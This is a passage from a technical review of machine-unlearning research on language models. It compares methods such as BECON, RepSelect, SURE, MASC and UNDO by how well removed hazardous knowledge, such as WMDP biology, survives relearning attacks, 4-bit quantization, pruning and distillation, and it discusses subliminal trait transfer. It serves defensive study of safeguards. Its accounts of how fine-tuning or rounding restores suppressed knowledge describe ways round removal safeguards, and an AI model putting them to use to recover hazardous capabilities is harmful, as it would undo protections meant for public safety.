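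Model immunization takes the same approach further. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard result about gradient descent. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, where the condition number κ is the loss's largest curvature divided by its smallest. After 100 steps, that factor is about 0.00003 if κ = 10 but 0.37 if κ = 100. Raising κ for hazardous data should therefore slow training on that data.

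But the formula is only an upper limit, and training can go faster than it suggests. Nguyen and colleagues show that the slope matters too, since gradient descent takes small steps where the loss is nearly flat. Their method, BECON, raises an estimate of κ and penalises the amount by which one training step would reduce the loss on harmful data. To a first approximation, this penalty is ρ times the slope, much like the one in sharpness-aware unlearning. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, reducing the slope helped far more than raising κ, and doing both helped most.

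BECON did much better when combined with NPO on the WMDP biology test than either of the versions above. Nguyen and colleagues measure unlearning as one minus accuracy. After relearning on 60 samples, the combination scored 0.64 (36% accuracy), against 0.37 (63% accuracy) for plain NPO. After three passes through a smaller set of samples, its score had hardly changed from its starting value of 0.74.

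The hardest tests of BECON used harmful requests rather than WMDP. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected copies of Llama-2-7B on harmful answers alone, for up to 100 passes, and compared BECON with two earlier defences, RepNoise and TAR. The figures are percentages of replies that a classifier flagged as harmful.

| Passes through the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
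| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |

BECON works very well against a short attack but makes almost no difference against a long one. The attacker in this test trained for longer and varied the step size but did not specifically target the flat regions or the uneven curvature, so the test was thorough but not adaptive. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

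BECON also shows a weakness in judging removal by relearning speed. It makes a certain kind of training inefficient, but nothing in its design erases facts. In principle, a treated model could relearn the material more slowly than a model that had never seen it, and so pass the relearning test while still containing the knowledge. Methods that need no training, such as Łucki and colleagues' removal of directions, would be a valuable second check on models treated this way.

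### Changing what the training alters

Two other groups try to make unlearning act on the knowledge itself. *Erase or Hide?* blames the failure of common methods on the suppressing neurons described earlier. It scores each neuron's contribution to an answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's output and P is the probability of the answer. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. Successful erasure should shrink the positive scores. In the methods tested, the main change was that the negative scores grew. The proposed remedy, called SSIUU, adds a penalty whenever a negative score changes from one training step to the next. The easiest way left to lower P is then to weaken the neurons that support the answer.

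The toughest test retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and recorded the highest accuracy on the rest across several training settings. For facts about celebrities in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, accuracy reached about 14 to 15% with SSIUU, 18 to 19% with NPO, and 48 to 55% with a version of gradient ascent that adds a retain loss. On TOFU's invented authors, where the untreated model scored 90, the heavier retraining raised the score from 18 to 38 with SSIUU and from 19 to 52 with the same version of gradient ascent.

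The celebrity results are hard to interpret. Each question had three options, and the test kept only questions the unlearned model had got wrong, so its starting score was 0% by design. A model that had lost the facts and was guessing would score about 33%. SSIUU's 14% and NPO's 18% are both below that, so neither is evidence that knowledge came back, and scores so far below chance could mean that some suppression survived the retraining. On TOFU, where the results are easier to interpret, SSIUU reduced recovery but did not stop it. The attacks did not target SSIUU's own mechanism, and the facts tested were far simpler than the contents of WMDP.

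Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) report the strongest results so far in *RepSelect*. They found that the directions in a model's hidden states that vary most across hazardous text mostly carry common material. In WMDP's biology text, the leading directions corresponded to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and even "the". Details specific to the hazardous material were in directions that varied much less. Ordinary unlearning methods put 33 to 41% of their measured changes into the top 50 directions, and a simulated attacker who fine-tuned the model put 34% of theirs there. Unlearning was therefore damaging representations the model also uses for ordinary text, in the same directions where fine-tuning would repair them.

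RepSelect weakens those directions before it updates the weights. For an input a to a layer, it computes

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ,

where the vᵢ are the leading directions, λᵢ is the strength of each, and λ_min is the smallest strength among them. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. RepSelect treats the error signals that flow back through the network in the same way. Only about 6% of its changes then fall in the top 50 directions.

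Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of material. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's behavior on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, then retrained the model for ten passes on related examples and recorded the worst result. Relative to the untreated model, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did. That advantage is partly due to the stopping rule, since NPO and RMU had barely unlearned anything on the WMDP biology questions when they reached the limit. RepSelect's own scores are therefore more informative. The table gives the average probability of each word of the unwanted answers. The last column is for an adaptive attacker who knew how RepSelect works, estimated the same directions, and concentrated the retraining where RepSelect had made its changes.

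| Model and material | Before any attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WMDP biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

Retraining restored almost none of the hazardous biology knowledge. Worked examples in the prompt did not restore it either, and MMLU scores stayed within one or two points of the original. The results were much weaker for animal abuse, which is a tendency rather than a body of facts. The retrained models scored only about 13% below untreated ones. Sondej and colleagues reply that the reduction applies to every word, so a 50-word answer becomes about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But that is the probability of one exact wording, and a model can give the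 same harmful answer in many others.

RepSelect is the only one of these four methods that has faced an adaptive attack, but its own developers ran the attack, on only two models and two kinds of material. The attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, so ordinary fine-tuning remains the strongest test that RepSelect has passed. Łucki and colleagues' experience with GCG is a reason for caution, because GCG had failed completely against CUT before a version designed for RMU succeeded.

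The size of the attack matters too. The retraining set for WMDP biology held 282 short texts, while Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their RMU models on 250 million tokens. BECON seemed nearly immune to retraining until the number of passes rose from 10 to 20. RepSelect prevented recovery under a small attack, whereas the sharpness-aware models and BECON did not fully prevent it under attacks with 60 samples. Showing that RepSelect removes knowledge would require a much longer retraining run and a never-trained model for comparison.

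## Quantizing a model after unlearning

Researchers usually do unlearning at 16-bit precision, but many people run the finished model at 4 bits to save memory. Simple rounding to 4 bits uses no text, so it can't teach the model anything about the forget set. If the rounded model recalls material from that set, the material must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing a model after unlearning often restores the knowledge it was meant to forget. They started with two models from MUSE, one that had memorised its news articles and one that had memorised its Harry Potter books. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own and with a retain loss. The retain loss was either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far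 the model's next-word probabilities had moved from the original model's.

Models unlearned with a retain loss kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. The table gives results for the books, before and after 4-bit rounding. Verbatim recall is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the real text. The other two columns measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, one for questions about the novels and the other for questions about fan-written material that the model was supposed to remember. All scores run from 0 to 100.

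| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of the novels | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
| NPO with KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |
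| RMU | 14.2 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 29.3 | 0.0 → 41.8 |

At full precision, the NPO-with-KL model recalled slightly less of the novels than the retrained model did, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Its verbatim recall was only 11.7 at 8 bits but rose to 70.9 at 4 bits, compared with 85.3 for the original model at 4 bits. The retrained model scored 13.6 at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding doesn't produce Harry Potter text in a model that never learned it. The treated model's retained knowledge also rose, which suggests that rounding had undone much of the unlearning, including its side effects.

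The 83% average is probably a percentage of the *rounded* original model's recall score, because Zhang and colleagues calculate their main example that way. As a percentage of the full-precision original's scores, recall on the two datasets averages about 62% after rounding, up from about 23% before, which is a smaller but still large increase.

Plain gradient ascent seemed immune to quantization, but only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep. Plain NPO and RMU had also cut retained knowledge to zero, but rounding restored part of it, along with some of the memorised text. Gradient ascent's updates don't shrink as NPO's do, so they may have moved the weights too far for rounding to undo.

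The more careful rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave almost the same results as simple rounding on the news articles. Both use general text to adjust how they round, so the rounding isn't tuned to preserve the unlearning.

### Why rounding can undo a small change

Zhang and colleagues blame the small size of the updates. Unlearning normally uses a low learning rate, and the retain loss holds the model close to where it started. Many weights in the original and treated models then round to the same value. For N bits, simple rounding computes

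Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here Δ is the gap between neighbouring levels, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block. In the paper's example the largest weight is 200, so Δ is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 ≈ 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 5 to 6. At 4 bits both values round to 0 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to 4.69 and 6.25, so a difference remains.

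If weights are spread evenly between quantization levels, a shift of 1 moves 4% of them (1/25) to a new level at 4 bits and 64% (1/1.56) at 8 bits.

The paper also claims that a weight change must exceed Δ to make any difference after rounding, which is too strong. With Δ = 25, a weight that rises from 12 to 13 crosses the boundary at 12.5, so its rounded value jumps from 0 to 25. If evenly spread weights all rise by 1, 4% of the rounded values jump by 25 and the rest don't change. The average change is 0.04 × 25 = 1, the same as before rounding. Rounding also preserves the average change for any other shift d smaller than Δ, since a fraction d/Δ of the weights each move by Δ.

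Rounding therefore keeps the average change and adds noise. The noise in each weight's change has a standard deviation of √(d(Δ − d)). For a shift of d = 1, this is 4.9 at 4 bits and 0.75 at 8 bits. A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so some of this noise cancels. If all the shifts push a neuron with n inputs in the same direction, their combined effect grows with n, while the noise grows only with √n. For small shifts, the ratio of effect to noise is about √(nd/Δ).

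Measurements in *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) allow a rough estimate of that ratio. After gradient ascent with ordinary retain training on the news articles, the average weight had moved by about 0.00003. With one rounding step for the whole model, Δ was 0.268 at 4 bits and 0.0167 at 8 bits. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, the ratio is about 0.7 at 4 bits and 2.7 at 8 bits, so the noise would outweigh the unlearning at 4 bits but not at 8. This is only an illustration, because real weights cluster around zero, real inputs differ in size, and practical methods use a separate step for each small block of weights.

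Mishra and Mehreen attribute the failure to overlap between the rounded weights of the treated and original models. When they used a separate step size for each table of weights, 99.94% of the weights matched at 4 bits. But 99.00% also matched at 8 bits, and 8-bit rounding does little harm to unlearning. Zhang and colleagues had used the same unlearning method on the same articles, and their model's verbatim recall stayed at 0.0 at 8 bits but rose to 25.0 at 4 bits. The 1% of weights that still differed at 8 bits must have been enough to preserve the unlearning, so high overlap can't explain the failure by itself.

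The way the models learned the books is another reason to doubt that only the size of a weight change determines whether it survives quantization. MUSE's developers fine-tuned the models on the text with the same learning rate that Zhang and colleagues later used for unlearning and, for the books, the same number of passes. Yet the memorised text survived 4-bit rounding much better than the unlearning did. The two runs may have moved the weights by different distances, but it seems likely that memorisation produced a change more robust to rounding.

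Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer an explanation along these lines. They treat rounding as an error e added to the weights W, and approximate its effect on the loss L as

L(W + e) ≈ L(W) + gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe,

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss. The same rounding error could therefore ruin the forgetting and leave general ability mostly intact, much as a small amount of fine-tuning does in Fan and colleagues' account of relearning.

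This evidence is also incomplete. Rounding errors do not point in random directions, and Kaya's work on refusals showed that rounding errors and shuffled errors of equal size can have different effects. A direct test would be to add random errors the same size as the rounding errors to an unlearned model and check whether the forgotten text comes back.

Only part of the original explanation still holds. Small updates are at risk because 4-bit rounding adds a lot of noise relative to their size. Larger updates should help, even if no individual weight moves by a full step. Two updates of equal size can also fare differently, depending on whether their effects add up across many weights or rely on a precise balance between weights.

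### Repeating the experiment

Later groups have reproduced the effect only in part. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues reran all six combinations of gradient ascent and NPO in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang reran several of them, along with RMU, in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026). The table shows verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books at full precision and at 4 bits. A dash means the group did not run that method.

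| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Abitante and colleagues | Di Gennaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | – |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 13.0 → 13.3 | 0.0 → 4.7 |
| NPO with KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 51.4 → 38.7 | 0.0 → 49.2 |
| RMU | 14.2 → 50.5 | – | 11.1 → 8.4 |

Abitante and colleagues saw almost no recovery after quantization. Some of their models had barely forgotten anything, so there was little to restore. NPO with KL still scored 51.4 on the books before quantization. On the news articles, gradient ascent with KL left the knowledge score at 63.1, compared with 63.7 for the original model. But their two gradient-ascent models with a retain loss had lost all verbatim recall of the books while keeping most of the knowledge they were meant to retain, and quantization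 did not restore that recall.

Rounding had opposite effects on the two RMU models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, RMU had severely damaged the model, and rounding repaired some of the damage. Di Gennaro and colleagues' RMU model had kept most of the knowledge it was meant to retain, and rounding lowered its recall of the novels further. The unlearning method alone evidently doesn't predict what rounding will do. The training settings matter at least as much, so a developer has to test the particular model they intend to release.

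Tests of verbatim recall can also miss part of the recovery. Di Gennaro and colleagues treated a model with gradient ascent and retain training. At 4 bits it still recited nothing, but its score on questions about the novels rose from 0.0 to 29.0. That score is closer to their rounded retrained model's (24.4) than to the rounded original's (38.1), so some of the increase may be general knowledge that the unlearning had suppressed along with the novels.

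### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger updates to fewer parts of the network. Their method, SURE, measures the slope of the forget loss for each module, such as one layer's attention block, and trains only the modules where the slope is steepest. In the main tests, they trained the top 1% or 10% of modules at ten times the usual learning rate.

In the book tests, adding SURE to NPO with KL cut verbatim recall at 4 bits from 70.9 to 16.1, close to the retrained model's level. It did not reduce knowledge of the novels, which scored 36.9 with SURE and 34.2 without it. The original model scored 36.8 after quantization. Adding SURE also lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep from 50.4 to 34.9.

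Adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain training removed both kinds of recall almost completely. But at 4 bits, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it avoids common falsehoods, dropped from 32.7 to 0.2, and its TriviaQA score, already low at 6.0, fell to zero. The large learning rate had apparently fit the model too closely to the retain set, which hurt its performance on everything else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

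Wang and colleagues try to make forgetting survive quantization. They find weights where the forget loss is sharply curved and the retain loss is not, then round the rows containing those weights during training so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding. They also train only the layers that matter more for forgetting than for retaining knowledge. For gradient ascent with KL on the news articles, knowledge of the forgotten articles at 4 bits was 50.9 without a fix, 34.6 with SURE and 33.0 with their method. Retained knowledge was 45.8, 32.5 and 38.9, respectively. The method also helped with GPTQ and AWQ, though slightly less, with knowledge scores of 37.9 and 36.9.

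Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train small add-on tables, a technique called LoRA that tolerates a much higher learning rate. They then merge the add-ons into the weights before rounding. When they used gradient ascent and KL to unlearn the novels, the model's knowledge of them was zero both before and after rounding, and its retained knowledge at 4 bits was about the same as the original model's after the same rounding. But zero is well below the retrained model's score, so it may indicate suppression. The same method barely worked on the news articles, where knowledge was still 60.1 before rounding.

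Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty to gradient ascent whenever the treated model's answer scores are too close to the original's:

penalty = average over all words k of max(0, ½ − |z′ₖ − zₖ|).

Here zₖ and z′ₖ are the original and treated models' scores for word k. The penalty disappears once every score has moved by at least half a point. Mishra and Mehreen argue that this forces the weights to move far enough to cross a rounding boundary. That doesn't follow, because thousands of tiny weight changes can together move a score by half a point.

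The paper's own results don't support QUAIL either. On the news articles at 4 bits, ordinary gradient ascent with retain training had a verbatim recall of 24.4. The ten QUAIL versions ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, and nine recalled more than the ordinary method. The original model rounded to 4 bits scored 36.2, so some QUAIL versions had hardly forgotten anything after rounding.

MASC, from Di Gennaro and colleagues, did much better. For each word of a forget-set text, it calculates a margin

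m = z − log Σ exp(zᵥ),

where z is the model's score for the correct next word and the sum runs over the most likely alternatives v. A large margin means that the forgotten word still beats its rivals. Training lowers the margins that are too high and leaves the others alone, then stops once few words in a small sample of the forget set exceed a threshold.

After 4-bit rounding, MASC's verbatim recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on the news articles and stayed at 0.9 on the books. Its knowledge scores at 4 bits were 28.8 on the news articles and 25.5 on the books, compared with 35.4 and 24.4 for rounded models retrained without the material. MASC took about a minute on the books, while NPO with KL took 43. But on the news articles, MASC also removed much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, lowering that score at full precision from 54.9 in the original model to 23.1.

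MASC's robustness may come from LoRA rather than from the margin. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained MASC through LoRA, which Abitante and colleagues had proposed as a protection against rounding by itself. Training all the weights with MASC instead, then testing the model at 4 bits, would show whether the margin protects against rounding without LoRA.

None of these results shows that the knowledge is gone, because larger or sturdier updates can survive rounding whether they erase a fact or only block it.

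### Hazardous knowledge and pruning

The main experiments used news and novels, which the models had memorised in a short final round of fine-tuning. Models pick up hazardous knowledge from scattered sources during pretraining, and such knowledge may respond differently to rounding. Zhang and colleagues ran one test closer to this case, using RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people. The original model scored 76.4 on questions about these people. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3, a recovery fraction of 44%. With NPO, rounding raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7. The effect therefore isn't limited to recently memorised text, although it was weaker here than in the worst cases with the novels.

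There is less evidence on WMDP. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method that changes the feed-forward weights in a few layers to push hidden states away from their original values. The method lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 74.2% to 28.4%, and *KUDA* reports no evident recovery on WMDP or MUSE at 8 or 4 bits. On MUSE's news articles, though, the unlearned model's knowledge score at full precision was 0.3, compared with 33.3 for a model retrained without them. So the method may suppress answers strongly enough that quantization doesn't restore them, without making the model resemble one that never learned the material.

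Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested pruning as well as quantization on WMDP. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B, including gradient ascent and RMU, and compressed the model before or after unlearning. For pruning, they used Wanda and SparseGPT to remove 25% to 75% of the weights. For quantization, they used GPTQ and AWQ to round the weights to 2 to 8 bits. From these and similar experiments on editing single facts, they conclude that compression hinders both unlearning and editing, and that the order of the steps matters.

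That conclusion covers more than compression restoring hazardous knowledge, since unlearning may also work less well on a model that is already compressed. Comparing the two orders doesn't fully separate these possibilities, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed their models again after unlearning even when they had compressed them first. Heavy pruning can also push WMDP accuracy toward 25% by damaging the whole model, which would hide any knowledge the pruning had uncovered.

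Łucki and colleagues restored much of an RMU model's WMDP score by deleting weights, but they chose those weights for that purpose. Ordinary pruning would remove the same weights only by chance.

A small student project in 2026 tested magnitude pruning and 4-bit rounding on a Llama model with one billion weights that had unlearned facts about some of TOFU's invented authors. When the unlearning method was NPO, removing 20% of the weights restored 42% of the lost probability of the correct answers, and 4-bit rounding restored 22%. With two other unlearning methods, recovery was at most 3% in any model that still worked. In a sample of 20 questions, neither the pruned nor the rounded NPO model produced the forgotten facts when it wrote its own answers. The evidence is weak because the project used one small model and did not repeat its runs, but like the larger studies, it suggests that the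 effect varies greatly with the method and the model.

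## Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Pruning, rounding and most unlearning methods start from the network that learned the unwanted material and leave much of that network in place. Distillation can train a new network only on the old one's outputs. If those outputs no longer show a dangerous ability, the new network may never acquire it. Lee and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 and built an unlearning method on it.

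### Same outputs, different starting weights

They ran a controlled comparison between their bilingual model, which imitated an English-only oracle almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly, and a student that started from random weights. The student trained to imitate the same oracle on the same English and Korean text until it matched the oracle about as closely as the bilingual model did.

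Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three networks on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean text in the bilingual model's pretraining. They tried ten step sizes and recorded the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The random student relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, and the same was true of multiplication and division.

The two students had the same teacher, training text and objective, and their outputs ended up nearly identical. Only their starting weights differed, so the faster student's advantage must have come from those weights and survived the training. Even near-perfect imitation therefore can't show that an ability is gone. This was also an idealised form of unlearning, since a developer who had an oracle to imitate could simply release it.

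Another possible explanation is that the bilingual model had trained for longer overall, and a better-trained network might learn any new language faster. Fine-tuning all three on a third language would have tested this. Longer training probably explains little of the gap, because the random student had processed about twice as much text as the oracle and relearned no faster.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

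Since developers rarely have an oracle, Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. They made these teachers with RMU, with a version of gradient ascent that adds a retain loss, and with MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next word equal probability in forget-set text. They then trained a randomly initialized student of the same design to copy the unlearned model's outputs on all the pretraining text, including the Korean.

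A student can learn very little about Korean from a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt. Unlearning raised the teacher's average loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 (ln 256,000) of a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 entries in Gemma's vocabulary. The student processed a great deal of Korean, but its target at every position was a nearly uniform distribution, which contains hardly any information about the next word.

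In every case, the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and some students came close to the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. RMU had left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, and a student can rebuild a skill from traces like this. RMU had also reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for MaxEnt. In their online account of the work, Lee and colleagues describe a small teacher that had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, but whose student was still vulnerable to relearning.

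Fabien Roger, who also works on unlearning, objected in the discussion there that the procedure resembles filtering. RMU disrupts a model only on text that looks hazardous, so distilling the unlearned model may amount to using it as a classifier that decides which text the new network learns from. Lee and colleagues replied that their method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. But Roger pointed out that a developer could also train a classifier on a small labelled sample and apply it to the rest. Lee and colleagues had not compared the two approaches directly.

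### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper compromise. The developer first unlearns the ability with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt. The result serves as the teacher, and a damaged copy of it becomes the student:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise.

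The noise is a set of random numbers like those used to start a new network. α sets how far the student moves from the teacher, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is an entirely new network. Finally, the student trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers the abilities the developer wants to keep.

Lee and colleagues mostly used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.30 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218, of which only 0.018 is noise. At these settings, UNDO mainly shrinks the weights. The choice of β affected the results much less than the choice of α.

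They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 and distilled each student until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or had gone through the pretraining data once. They measured robustness on a scale where 0% means the student relearns as easily as the unlearned model and 100% means it resists as well as a model trained on filtered data. More damage (a higher α) gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, values below about 0.55 helped little.

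At the strongest settings, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data while using 60 to 80% of its compute. That figure counts training steps but not the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, running it adds roughly a third to the compute for each step, so with otherwise equal steps the range would be about 80 to 107%. Neither range includes the original pretraining. UNDO therefore makes most sense for a developer who already has a model, or who was going to distil it anyway.

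Roger called partial protection "brutally expensive" because 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute for retraining. He had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. He later conceded that a weak version that used little compute could be a useful trial before a full distillation run. Lee and colleagues advised against treating the percentages as fixed. They were surprised that distillation took about as long as pretraining in their small models, and they suspected that they had pretrained too briefly or chosen a poor distillation setting.

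In the language and arithmetic tests, UNDO resisted retraining better than the other methods, including sharpness-aware unlearning and RepNoise, which failed under longer retraining. But the language models had only 100 million weights and the arithmetic models only 300 million. All the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and the longest ran for 500 steps.

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, draws a broader conclusion in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that a network's weights support many behaviours at once, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of the structure, and that the search for robust, low-compute unlearning may be misguided. He thinks robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it. Sondej and colleagues' RepSelect may be a counterexample because it resisted relearning without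 that much damage, though only against a small attack.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They had trouble with the texts that accompany the benchmark because the hazardous and harmless ones differ in many incidental ways, and a method could learn to tell them apart without targeting the hazardous knowledge. So they had another language model turn both sets into questions and answers in the same format.

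They unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank every weight by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0), and then distilled. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, with both unlearning methods, under several kinds of fine-tuning attack. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to relearning, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown in small models.

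They attribute this to training the student too little. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma. With so little training, they could not apply more damage, as the MMLU scores after repair show.

| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues had compared UNDO with other methods on the small models at α = 0.6. At that setting, Gemma did no better than chance. To recover from that much damage, the small models had needed about 35% of their pretraining text in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test. The same shares for Gemma would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, over a thousand times what the researchers used.

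The scores support the paper's explanation for the lost general knowledge, but they don't show that a fully repaired Gemma would still resist relearning. The experiments also didn't include a Gemma trained without the hazardous material for comparison.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Another finding from 2025 raises doubts about using a damaged copy as the student. Alex Cloud, who also worked on UNDO, and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite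 animal, the copy names cats more often than before.

The effect depends heavily on the two models starting from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a simple case in which the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. When the two networks are close, one training step changes the student's weights by approximately

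Δ = η JᵀJ (θ_T − θ_S),

where θ_T and θ_S are the teacher's and student's weights, η is the step size, and J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Multiplying Δ by the gap between the two networks gives

Δ · (θ_T − θ_S) = η ‖J(θ_T − θ_S)‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the networks start far apart, the approximation fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

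Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this mechanism on a network that recognises handwritten digits in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that were not used in its training. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to match only the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each update that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

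Subliminal learning in language models is much weaker when the teacher and student start from different weights, but it doesn't always disappear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of tests with small Pythia models and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every control's. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

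| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

One student in the last group gained 61 points, so initializing a student separately from its teacher does not always prevent transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the transfer seen between identical models, so some of the signal was evidently in how often each number appeared.

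Skills are more complex than preferences, but they can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed anything connected with counting or spelling and fine-tuned the original model on the remaining answers. Its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the model trained to count.

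They also trained a teacher model on an arbitrary numerical function that could not have appeared in pretraining data. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the function's outputs. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best straight-line fit. The student picked up the function only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the words alone learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function. UNDO also trains the student on probabilities.

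### Whether this threatens a damaged copy

UNDO's student starts from the teacher's own weights, which may still contain the hidden ability. Substituting UNDO's formula into the gap between the two networks gives

θ_T − θ_S = α(θ_T − β × noise).

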